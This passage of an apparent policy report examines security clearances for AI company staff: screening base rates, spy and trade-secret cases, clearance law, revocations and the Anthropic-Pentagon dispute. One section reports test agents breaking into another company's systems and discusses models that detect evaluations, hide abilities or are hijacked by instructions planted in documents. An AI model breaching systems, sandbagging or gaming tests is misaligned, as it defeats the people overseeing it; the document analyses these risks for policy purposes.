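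The council's committee worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed the polygraph was more accurate than the research supports. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people fail, and 1,598 of them are loyal. If they set it so that only 41 people fail, eight spies pass.

Foreign intelligence services can also train their agents to beat the polygraph. The committee had no proof that this works against a skilled examiner, but considered it a serious danger. Montes's training in Cuba included practice polygraphs. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow.

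Another CIA officer, Harold James Nicholson, did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995, sixteen months after he began selling secrets to the Russians. The result prompted surveillance and an inquiry into his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him a year later. The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening staff at federal agencies. It recommended that agencies, if they use the test at all, treat the result as a reason to investigate, as happened with Nicholson, and never as grounds for dismissal.

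### The arithmetic of rare spies

The same problem affects any check for something rare. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are hostile, and its check catches 80 per cent of hostile people but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The check would flag four of the five hostile staff and about 250 of the other 4,995. The company would then have about 254 suspects, four of them hostile, and would have cleared the fifth hostile person.

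The result depends on some assumptions much more than others:

| Change to the example | People flagged | Hostile people among them | Chance that a flagged person is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 254 | 4 | 1 in 63 |
| The check catches all five | 255 | 5 | 1 in 51 |
| The check wrongly flags 0.5 per cent instead of 5 | 29 | 4 | 1 in 7 |
| Everyone flagged takes a second, independent check of equal quality | 16 | 3 | 1 in 5 |
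| The company checks only the 200 people who can reach the weights, and all five hostile staff are among them | 14 | 4 | 1 in 3 |

Catching more spies hardly improves the odds that a given suspect is guilty, because almost all suspects are false alarms. Reducing false alarms helps much more. A second check also helps a great deal, though it means missing about one more spy. It helps only if it uses different evidence, because two questionnaires checked against the same credit file will produce the same errors. Doctors routinely follow a crude test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council noted that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph.

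Checking a small group is the most practical improvement for an AI company. The last row of the table is optimistic because it assumes that every hostile employee has reached a job near the weights. But a spy would try to get such a job, and a company can examine 200 people far more thoroughly than 5,000.

What the company does with the names also matters. If it dismissed all 254 people, it would lose 5 per cent of its staff to remove four insiders. If it instead required a colleague to approve what those people do with the weights, the 250 mistakes would be tolerable. Refusing a clearance is closer to dismissal, because it bars a person from all classified files at that level.

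The example probably assumes too many spies, and if spies are rarer, the odds in every row are worse. If a company's 5,000 staff became spies at the rate of known cases among cleared Americans, there would be a new case about once every five or six centuries. Undetected spies would raise this rate, as would the fact that an AI company is a much richer target than the average cleared workplace, but nobody knows by how much.

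### Penalties and fear of discovery

Herbig's study covers only offenders, whom the penalties failed to deter, and nobody can count the people who considered spying and decided against it. Of the offenders who began spying after 1989, 59 per cent volunteered, and some walked into or telephoned foreign embassies even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watched those embassies.

The penalties for giving away secrets can be severe. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, received a 30-year sentence for trying to give classified information from memory to FBI agents posing as Russians. But the threat of punishment works better on people who want money and a quiet life than on people who accept the consequences. Edward Snowden, a cleared contractor who gave National Security Agency documents to journalists in 2013, is the clearest example of this limit. He revealed his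 own identity within days of the first stories, so he had evidently accepted that he would face prosecution or exile.

The share of offenders who spied for five years or longer fell from 37 per cent among those who began before 1980 to 26 per cent among those who began in the 1980s and 18 per cent among those who began later. Better monitoring may explain part of this. But Herbig's data end in 2015, so a spy who began in 2008 and had not been caught by then is missing from them. This makes recent spying careers look shorter than they are.

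The National Research Council rejected the polygraph as a means of detection but thought it probably had some value as a deterrent and in prompting confessions. That value depends on people believing the test works. The council warned that the same belief could lead officials to neglect other precautions. An AI company could likewise neglect other precautions with staff who hold government clearances.

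### Noticing that someone has changed

Because so few people are planning to spy when they apply for access, Herbig and Wiskoff recommended devoting more effort to people who already have it. A quarter of the spies they studied had gone through a crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they first tried to spy. At least six passed a new round of vetting while they were spying. This did not surprise Herbig and Wiskoff, because vetting was never designed to find espionage in progress.

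Rules that require people to report on themselves can fail when those people have something to hide. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US Pacific Command with a Top Secret clearance, had an affair with a Chinese graduate student and passed nuclear war plans to her. He was required to disclose foreign contacts, but he listed her on the form under a masculine version of her name.

Colleagues are sometimes better placed to notice trouble, and Herbig and Wiskoff credit their reports with the capture of some spies. Other spies were able to continue because people did not report them. Superiors had warned Jack Teixeira, a young airman who posted classified documents in an online chat group, after seeing him look at intelligence he had no reason to read. Air Force investigators found in 2023 that members of his unit had failed to tell security officials all they knew. Emails that the anthrax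 suspect Bruce Ivins sent a colleague were similarly not passed on.

Continuous vetting was meant to reduce this dependence on people coming forward. But 68 per cent of the offenders who began spying after 1989 were not paid, so espionage often leaves no trace in the records that the automated checks cover. These checks are therefore more likely to identify someone a foreign service could exploit than someone it has already recruited.

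It is hard to establish how often they do even that. The number of alerts is rising, but the alerts could reflect real problems or false alarms. To find out, one would need to know how many alerts led the government to withdraw a clearance, and how many of the people who lost clearances had done something worse than miss a payment.

### The Google engineer

In their letter to AI companies, the senators cited the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer. Ding came to the United States in 2010, joined Google in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began copying confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files, which concerned the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models, not a model's weights.

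According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors say that a Chinese start-up had meanwhile offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and that Ding founded another company in China in 2023, both without Google's knowledge. They also say that an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as though Ding was at work while Ding was in China promoting the new company.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended at the time that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year for the trade-secret counts. MLex's *Former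 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network.

A rule that only cleared people could see these files would have stopped Ding, along with every other non-citizen at Google. If Ding had been a naturalised citizen, the outcome would have depended on the vetting. An investigation in 2019 would have come three years before the first upload, and prosecutors alleged nothing from that period. Once cleared, Ding would have had to report foreign travel. Ding hid the Chinese companies from Google and would probably have hidden them from the government too, but officials might have noticed an unreported trip to China in late 2022, months after the copying began.

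Google could have stopped the theft sooner by blocking or flagging large uploads to personal accounts, whoever made them. Tougher penalties might also have deterred Ding. The sentencing guidelines suggested at most six months for him, while Hoffman received 30 years. But that gap exists mainly because Hoffman's case involved classified information and Ding's involved trade secrets, so giving Google's staff clearances would not have closed it.

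### The recorder at OpenAI

The OpenAI case has not reached trial, and the engineer, a Saudi citizen, pleaded not guilty on November 6. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) outlines the complaint. On September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded it had been there about two days. Cameras had filmed the engineer on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to use.

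Prosecutors charged the engineer with illegally intercepting conversations, not espionage. They allege that he asked AI chatbots for help building the device, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). A court filing described by NDTV also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. His lawyer denies any foreign involvement. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

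Even if every allegation is true, the clearance process probably would not have helped, except by excluding him as a foreigner. An investigation would have recorded ties to Saudi Arabia that he did not hide, since he had spoken of hoping to work in its technology industry one day. A duty to report foreign contacts might have revealed the royal's approach, if he had complied. If the contact began after OpenAI hired him in July 2025, no check at hiring could have found it.

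The way defence contractors secure rooms is useful here. They hold classified discussions in rooms where they control who enters and which devices come in, and these controls also guard against visitors and cleaners. OpenAI used this conference room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Its security team found the recorder quickly, which suggests that regular searches of such rooms are more useful than another questionnaire.

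### Insiders that are not people

AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. An agent that runs experiments may read the code base, start training runs and use an employee's credentials, so it can misuse authorised access much as a person can. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of the closed environments where researchers test new models. OpenAI says it now does so.

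Vetting is of little use for AI agents. An agent has no relatives abroad whom a government could threaten and no bank account to check, and the threat of prison does not deter it. An outsider may also be able to take control of an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads, without recruiting anyone. A company could clear every engineer on a project and still leave the model weights accessible to an agent that no investigator had examined.

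Companies can run the same AI agent through thousands of staged temptations and record everything it does, which they could never do with a person. A capable model might detect the test and behave well, as a trained spy does in an interview, so passing is limited evidence that the model can be trusted.

If a company has five hostile people among 5,000 staff, it can hope that the rest will notice them, but 5,000 agents running on one flawed model may all share the flaw. If they do, having a second agent approve the first one's actions would add little, since two copies of the same model are likely to make the same bad decision. The need-to-know rule carries over to agents more easily. A company can give an agent only the files for its current task and withdraw access when the task ends. If it also erases the agent's stored notes, it need not worry about what the agent will remember, as it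 must with a researcher who moves to another job.

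## Secrecy, dissent and the power to withdraw a clearance

A clearance also limits what loyal people may say for the rest of their lives, and the government can withdraw it. Both effects matter at AI companies because warnings about new models often come from the people who build or test them.

### What a cleared person gives up

Every cleared person signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, that binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. They also agree to give the government any money they earn from an unauthorised disclosure.

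People with access to compartmented information must agree to submit some of their writing for official review before showing it to anyone without clearance. This applies to anything, including fiction, that describes such information or may derive from it. Reviewers have 30 working days to reply. The courts enforce such agreements strictly. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still made Snepp hand over the profits.

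Suppose a researcher at Tamarack, the invented AI company, once worked on an intelligence contract and learned from a secret test that models tend to hide a certain ability. Two years later, the researcher finds the same tendency in a commercial model. The finding is new and belongs to Tamarack, but publishing it could look like a leak. A cautious person would submit the paper for review and wait six weeks, or leave the finding out. The rules on reporting foreign travel and close foreign friends are less of a burden because, unlike the duty of secrecy, they end when the clearance does.

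### Hearings and courts

Losing a clearance can shut someone out of their profession. *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned an engineer who was general manager of a private firm that made equipment for the armed services. The government revoked his clearance over alleged Communist associations, relying partly on informants he could not question. The firm dismissed him, no one else would hire him as an aeronautical engineer, and he became a draughtsman on about a quarter of his old salary.

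The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene on narrow grounds. It held that officials could not take away someone's chosen profession without letting them confront their accusers when neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorised such a procedure. It did not decide whether the Constitution would allow the procedure if they had authorised it. Two years later, in *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Court ruled against Rachel Brawner, who could still work as a cook elsewhere after a commanding officer barred her from a naval gun factory without a hearing.

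President Eisenhower answered the *Greene* ruling in 1960 with an order that still governs contractors' staff. They receive written reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where they can bring a lawyer and cross-examine the witnesses against them, except for some confidential informants. The head of a department can skip the procedure by finding that it would endanger national security. Officials can suspend someone's access before any hearing, and a person who loses must normally wait a year to reapply.

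A person who loses at the hearing will get little help from the courts. Thomas Egan lost a labourer's job at a submarine base when the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the board that hears civil servants' appeals could not review the reasons for the refusal. The Court thought that predicting whether someone might betray secrets was a job for specialists. The board could check that the job required a clearance and that the Navy had followed its procedures.

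The *Egan* ruling interpreted a statute, but Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, pointed out that officials cite it to claim almost unchecked constitutional power. Courts have also read it broadly. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided that judges could not hear even a constitutional challenge to the substance of an individual clearance decision, at least unless Congress changed the law. It declined to hear several claims, including one that officials had punished the plaintiff for his speech.

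Judges in Washington will still examine how officials reached a decision. The same court has allowed claims that clearance questions violated the right against self-incrimination, and that an employee prompted a clearance investigation by knowingly reporting false information. But this leaves a gap when officials hide their real reason for punishing someone. If an adjudicator's written reasons cite a researcher's undeclared trip abroad, but the real reason is an article criticising the Pentagon, a judge probably cannot look beyond the written reasons.

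### Whistleblowers

A presidential directive of 2012 and a statute of 2014 forbid agencies to use clearance decisions to punish people for reporting wrongdoing through approved channels, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. The press is not an approved channel for classified matters. Someone who suffers reprisal can appeal within the agency and then to a panel of inspectors general. The panel can only recommend a remedy, and the statute gives no right to challenge the merits of the clearance decision in court.

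These laws protect reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Many worries about AI don't fit well into any of these categories. For example, a Tamarack researcher might find that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Nobody has broken a law in that case, and an inspector might decide that the danger is neither substantial nor specific.

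Another federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report such problems. It restricts their employers but not the officials who decide on clearances, and it doesn't cover work for intelligence agencies. California's SB 53 protects staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, though mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. As a state law, it cannot stop a federal agency from withdrawing a clearance.

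### The argument against clearances for AI staff

These gaps support a serious objection to making clearances a condition of AI work. The executive branch could then end a researcher's career with a decision that no court would review on its merits. Presidents have already used clearances against critics. AI safety depends partly on staff who are willing to say that a model is dangerous or that a company is hiding something, and a clearance requirement meant to protect AI from spies could remove some of them or frighten them into silence.

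Robert Oppenheimer's case is the obvious precedent. He had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, and then advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of nuclear weapons. In 1949 he chaired a committee that recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, citing his old Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After nearly a month of hearings in 1954, a three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The commissioners also voted against restoring it, four to one, the day before his consultancy was due to expire.

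The Oppenheimer case partly supports the fear of punishment for technical advice. Oppenheimer had admitted lying to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, which any adjudicator would take seriously. The commission's majority based its decision on his character and associations and said it had not relied on his views about the bomb. But the board's majority had found his conduct on the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to raise doubts about using him again. An AI researcher who advised officials, at their request, that a model was not ready to control weapons would be in much the same position.

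The hearing did little to protect Oppenheimer. He received written charges and his lawyers could cross-examine witnesses, much as Greene later won the right to do. But his lawyers had no clearance, so they could not see some of the documents that the commission's lawyer used, and the FBI was listening to his conversations with them. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, threw out the decision because the process had been flawed.

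Oppenheimer's career survived the loss of his clearance, which weakens the claim that losing one ends a career. He was able to run the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton until 1966 because theoretical physics was open to people without clearances. Greene could not go on working as an engineer because his field required one. The effect on an AI researcher would depend on how much of the field a clearance rule covered. If it covered only the people who can copy model weights, someone who lost a clearance could go on doing research. If it covered everyone at the handful of companies that train frontier models, that person would be in Greene's position and might find work only at a smaller firm or abroad.

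### Revocations since 2025

On March 22, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a list of people. *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (ACLU of the District of Columbia, 2026) names Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and Letitia James, the New York attorney general, among them. Trump also issued orders against law firms that had investigated him, sued him or represented his opponents, and federal judges blocked several of those orders.

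Mark Zaid, a lawyer for government whistleblowers who was also on the list, sued. One of his clients had made the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment, and Trump had publicly called Zaid a "sleazeball". In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to restore his clearance while the case continued. Judge Amir Ali found on the early evidence that the government had revoked it only because Zaid represented clients opposed to the government. Without the clearance, Zaid had lost much of his practice, since he could not read even a complaint he had helped a client file.

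The court could hear Zaid's challenge because the government admitted that it had revoked his clearance without notice, a hearing or an investigation. Nobody had assessed him, so the judge could rule on the method without second-guessing an expert's prediction. An administration wanting to avoid that result could run an ordinary review and find grounds in the person's file. According to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*, the government reinstated Zaid's clearance in January 2026 but left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would try to revoke it again for new reasons.

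The government went further on appeal in May 2026, when one of its lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that a president could revoke a clearance because of someone's race or religion, or because they refused to pay a $1 million bribe. The lawyer said no court could review the decision (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

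The people on these lists were mostly politicians, former officials and lawyers, and there is no public case of an AI researcher losing a clearance over views on safety. The nearest case in the technology industry is that of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. In April 2025 Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and suspended those of other people at SentinelOne, the security company where he worked. Krebs resigned a week later. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances. A company with hundreds of cleared engineers would have far more to lose by keeping an outspoken employee.

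### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government can already put heavy pressure on an AI company without changing anyone's clearance, as its dispute with Anthropic showed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the background in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). DCSA had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Anthropic's contract terms at the time already barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those two.

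On February 24, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, threatening otherwise to label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model. The first threat treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

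Judge Rita Lin found in August that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. The government's only explanation was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. Government lawyers had by then conceded that Anthropic had no back door into models running on the Pentagon's systems. The remaining claim was that officials could not trust a company that had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

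In September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a two-to-one majority, found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. The majority had "no quarrel" with the Californian ruling, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought the law concerned what the company does, not its motives. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

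Supporters of clearances can argue that this weakens the objection, since a government that wants to punish dissent already has other means. Anthropic says the Pentagon's security risk label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* notes. Anthropic's staff kept their clearances during the dispute.

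A clearance requirement would let the government act against individuals as well as companies. Anthropic could hire lawyers, and two courts examined the government's reasons for labelling it. A researcher who lost a clearance after an individual review could not get a court to examine the reasons, and the decision would still count against them at their next employer. In March 2026 a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). They would have had more reason to hesitate if the Pentagon decided whether they could keep doing their jobs.

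### The dismissals at OpenAI

AI companies also dismiss people over secrecy. The Wall Street Journal reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's security team called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. It dismissed all three on October 1, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

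OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders objected to their use of disappearing messages on the app Signal. The company agrees that it had not approved Signal but says this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Wang says OpenAI cited repeated access to an executive's email, and that Wang had asked the company to switch off this access nearly a year earlier. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the non-profit that investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the company blamed the way he had communicated with METR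 and put nothing in writing.

OpenAI has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. The case still shows why staff who speak up matter. The three had been urging companies not to adopt designs that would let models reason without writing down their steps, which would make misbehaviour harder to catch. An outsider could warn about this in general terms, as Greenblatt did, but only insiders could know whether their company was about to do it. Warnings also come from other sources. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published the detailed account.

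A clearance would have given Korbak, Balesni and Wang more procedural protection, but it could also have made it harder for them to change employers. A defence contractor's employee gets written reasons and a hearing before permanently losing a clearance, which is more than the three say they got from OpenAI. But contractors must report damaging information about cleared staff to the government, and the adjudicative guidelines cover the mishandling of company secrets. One employer's disputed accusation could therefore enter a government file and stop someone from taking a similar job at a rival. Without clearances, the three can work for any company that will hire them.

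### Outside testers

Companies increasingly let outside specialists examine their models and safety measures. Anthropic announced in October that METR's staff would have "employee-like access" to its systems, though employees should not tell them about model architectures. OpenAI ran a trial that placed researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

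If people needed a clearance to work with unreleased models, the outside groups that test those models would need one too. A small non-profit would have to find a sponsor, name cleared managers and explain any foreign donors, and most of its testers from abroad could not take part. The government would also gain control over who checks the models it buys. If METR reported that a model the Pentagon relied on was unsafe, officials could delay the next test by suspending a few clearances.

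Advisers who depend on the government for access have had their work threatened before. JASON, a group of academic scientists with clearances, has advised the US government since 1960. In 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew the contract that supported it, and the group continued only because the National Nuclear Security Administration took over the funding. Still, some outside testers should hold clearances, because people without them can't examine how a model behaves on a classified network, and a company's own cleared staff have an interest in the result.

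### Making a clearance harder to abuse

Requiring clearances for only a few jobs would do the most to meet the objection. If Tamarack required them only for the few dozen people who can copy its weights, a researcher who lost one could move to other work at the company. Tamarack would have to avoid including its safety researchers by accident. Some of them need close access to the weights to study a model's internal workings, but they could do much of this work on servers that don't let them copy anything.

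Independent review would help those who do need a clearance. The administrative judges who hear contractors' cases work for the Pentagon. Congress could let a panel outside the agency, or a federal court, examine the reasons for a revocation. Justice White, joined by two other justices, argued in his dissent in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that existing law already allowed a hearing into the reasons while protecting secrets. Federal judges also regularly handle classified evidence in criminal trials, so they could probably handle a clearance file.

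*Lee* left room for Congress to act, though the president might argue that Congress has no power to do this. In the May hearing, the government's own lawyer listed a change in the law as a remedy for abuse, along with impeachment and elections, according to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*.

Congress could also forbid officials to revoke a clearance because the holder lawfully reported an AI risk to a regulator, a member of Congress or an authorised tester, or criticised government policy without revealing secrets. The motive would be hard to prove. Zaid and Anthropic won in the lower courts partly because officials had announced their reasons in speeches and social media posts, and a more careful official would not do that. The law could make a retaliatory motive harder to hide by requiring a written, individual assessment before any revocation,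 and by making the government show that it would have revoked the clearance even without the speech.

Procedural rules can restrain officials even when the order comes from the top. Law&Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court told intelligence agencies to follow their own rules on reassignment and appeal before dismissing officers who had worked on diversity programmes. The officers had a right to that process but not to keep their jobs.

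More review would slow the removal of a real spy, so decisions about access should be separate from punishment. Officials could still suspend a suspect's access to the weights within the hour, as long as the person kept their salary and an independent reviewer had a fixed deadline to decide the case. The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program, for people who handle nuclear weapons, already comes close to this.

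## Proposals to clear AI staff, and what each would take

Supporters of a clearance requirement have made proposals ranging from faster clearances for a few security staff to moving all frontier research into government facilities. A requirement would give officials power over people whose warnings the public may need to hear, but supporters think the theft of a frontier model would be worse.

### The argument for clearances

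The proposals rest on four premises:

1. Hostile states will try hard to steal frontier AI.
2. They will often do it through insiders.
3. Government vetting can identify dangerous insiders whom a company's own checks would miss.
4. Preventing those thefts is worth the talent and speed that vetting costs.

If all four are true, the government should vet at least the staff who could do the most damage.

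Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than twenty specialists in AI, cybersecurity and government for *AI Security Priorities*. The specialists consistently said that states were already targeting American AI.

The evidence about insiders is good but incomplete. Gekker and colleagues point to North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote technology jobs at American companies. They also cite the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, but a judge has since thrown out his espionage convictions, which makes the case weaker evidence of state involvement. Outsiders can also get in without an employee's help, as Hacktron AI researchers did at OpenAI in July. States will probably use insiders often, but nobody has shown that they prefer insiders to hacking.

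Gekker and colleagues are only partly right that ordinary commercial checks cannot reveal whether someone is open to blackmail over money, has troubling contacts with foreign intelligence, or could be coerced. The SL5 task force's draft has companies ask about debts and relatives abroad, so companies mainly lack access to intelligence files. The North Korean workers would have struggled to get past an in-person interview and a careful identity check, neither of which needs the government. Government vetting adds most when an agency already holds information about the candidate, and it failed to stop Ana Montes, whom Cuba had recruited before she applied.

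The claim that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks is the hardest to defend, because it depends on how many people the rule covers. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive rules could slow research and put off talented people. The specialists they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft as the most important priority for AI security and did not place vetting in the top ten. Vetting came tenth on a score that weighed importance against effort and how much others were already doing. These rankings come from 14 workshop participants and seven people who judged how hard each idea would be, so small differences in rank mean little. Still, the group seems to have seen vetting as a fairly easy improvement and not as the main defence.

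The four premises support government vetting, but not necessarily clearances. The government already vets people who handle pathogens without giving them access to secrets.

### Who has proposed what

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He argued that AI companies were close to defenceless against state espionage, and wanted their researchers to hold clearances, work in secure facilities and share secrets only within small groups. He predicted that the US government would take over the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could protect it. Clearances were part of that prediction, so he wrote little about how to clear staff at companies that stay private.

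Gekker and colleagues want the government to help existing AI companies obtain facility clearances, which would require training more facility security officers and building systems to process applications. Companies could then bid for classified contracts and receive classified warnings. For staff who neither work on those contracts nor receive such warnings, the researchers suggest internal systems modelled on clearances, with legal authority for some of the government's checks. They leave open which companies the rules would cover, who would enforce them, and how the government would protect trade secrets it learned.

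The plan most focused on SL5 is Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Nevo, who also led the RAND study that defined the five security levels, proposes that the federal cybersecurity agency and DCSA design a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. Nevo cites the rules for nuclear power plants as a precedent and accepts that employment law might need exceptions. The plan would also speed up clearances for key industry staff so that agencies could share secret intelligence with them.

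Nevo argues for government involvement because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft. A foreign state might plant a hidden flaw in a model and leave it unused until a war, and the company's profits would not suffer in the meantime. Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Nevo therefore wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 over two to three years without requiring anyone to use them yet. That approach suits vetting particularly well, because an eight-month investigation needs to start before a model turns out to be dangerous.

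Congress has considered narrower measures. Gekker and colleagues cite a provision of the 2026 defence authorisation act (Section 1627 in the version they used) that would set risk-based requirements for companies that contract with the Pentagon on AI. These would cover the physical security and cybersecurity of AI systems the Pentagon buys, including protection against insiders. According to ClearanceJobs, a separate provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act calls for an "AI Security Playbook" that would cover the protection of model weights, insider threats and clearance decisions. The Director of National Intelligence would consult AI developers about it. As described, neither provision would require a researcher on a purely commercial model to hold a clearance.

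### Four designs compared

These proposals lead to four broad designs, which differ mainly in whom they cover and what gives the government its authority.

| Design | Authority it needs | Who pays for vetting | What staff do while they wait | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only people on classified work, as now | Existing orders and contracts | The government | Commercial work | DCSA, by withdrawing the facility clearance |
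| Sponsor clearances for the few who can reach weights | A change to the 1995 order, or a genuine need for classified briefings | A sponsoring agency | Supervised work near the weights | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| Vet staff under a new law, without classifying their work | An act of Congress | Whoever Congress chooses | Supervised work after a quick check, if the law allows it | A regulator, with fines and orders to stop work |
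| Classify frontier work and clear everyone | Government ownership, or an act of Congress | The government | Unclassified work, if any is left | Federal agencies and prosecutors |

RAND's study of security regimes in other industries helps with the last column. Mitch and colleagues describe a mandatory regime under a regulator, an approval scheme for companies that sell to the government, a certification scheme run by industry, and voluntary cooperation. They judge that the mandatory regime would provide the most security and cost companies the most. They reasoned from seven case studies and a set of interviews, since nobody has tried any of the four on AI developers.

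### Clearing only people on classified work

The present system needs no new authority, and the slowest step for newcomers, getting a facility clearance, may become quicker. DCSA aims to finish vetting 90 per cent of companies for facility clearances and foreign ownership within 14 days of receiving their paperwork, and the rest within 30. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. Even if DCSA misses these targets by a wide margin, more AI companies could take on classified work.

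The government pays the direct cost of investigations. DCSA charges the agencies that order them, of which there were more than 105 in 2022 (DCSA, 2022). A company pays for its own security officers and secure rooms, and for the time its staff lose.

This leaves the commercial weights as exposed as before. Mitch and colleagues point out that companies can offer models to agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls where they develop the models. Their approval scheme would close this gap through purchasing rules. The White House budget office would require developers to get approval before agencies could use their models, and the office that already approves cloud services would run the scheme. Outside assessors would test each company, and approval might last two years.

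The required level of security would depend on how agencies used the model. A company whose model analysed Secret or Top Secret data would need the equivalent of SL5, which could require vetting of staff who never handle classified files. The government would use its buying power instead of legal compulsion, so Congress would not need to pass a new law.

This rule would be hard to apply soon. Gekker and colleagues estimate that SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies, so a strict version would keep every frontier model off secret networks until about 2031. The Pentagon already uses these models on such networks and would not want to lose them. A company could also decide that government sales were not worth the trouble. A workable version would start with lower requirements, probably including vetting for the people who can copy weights, and raise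 them on a published timetable.

### Sponsoring the few who can reach the weights

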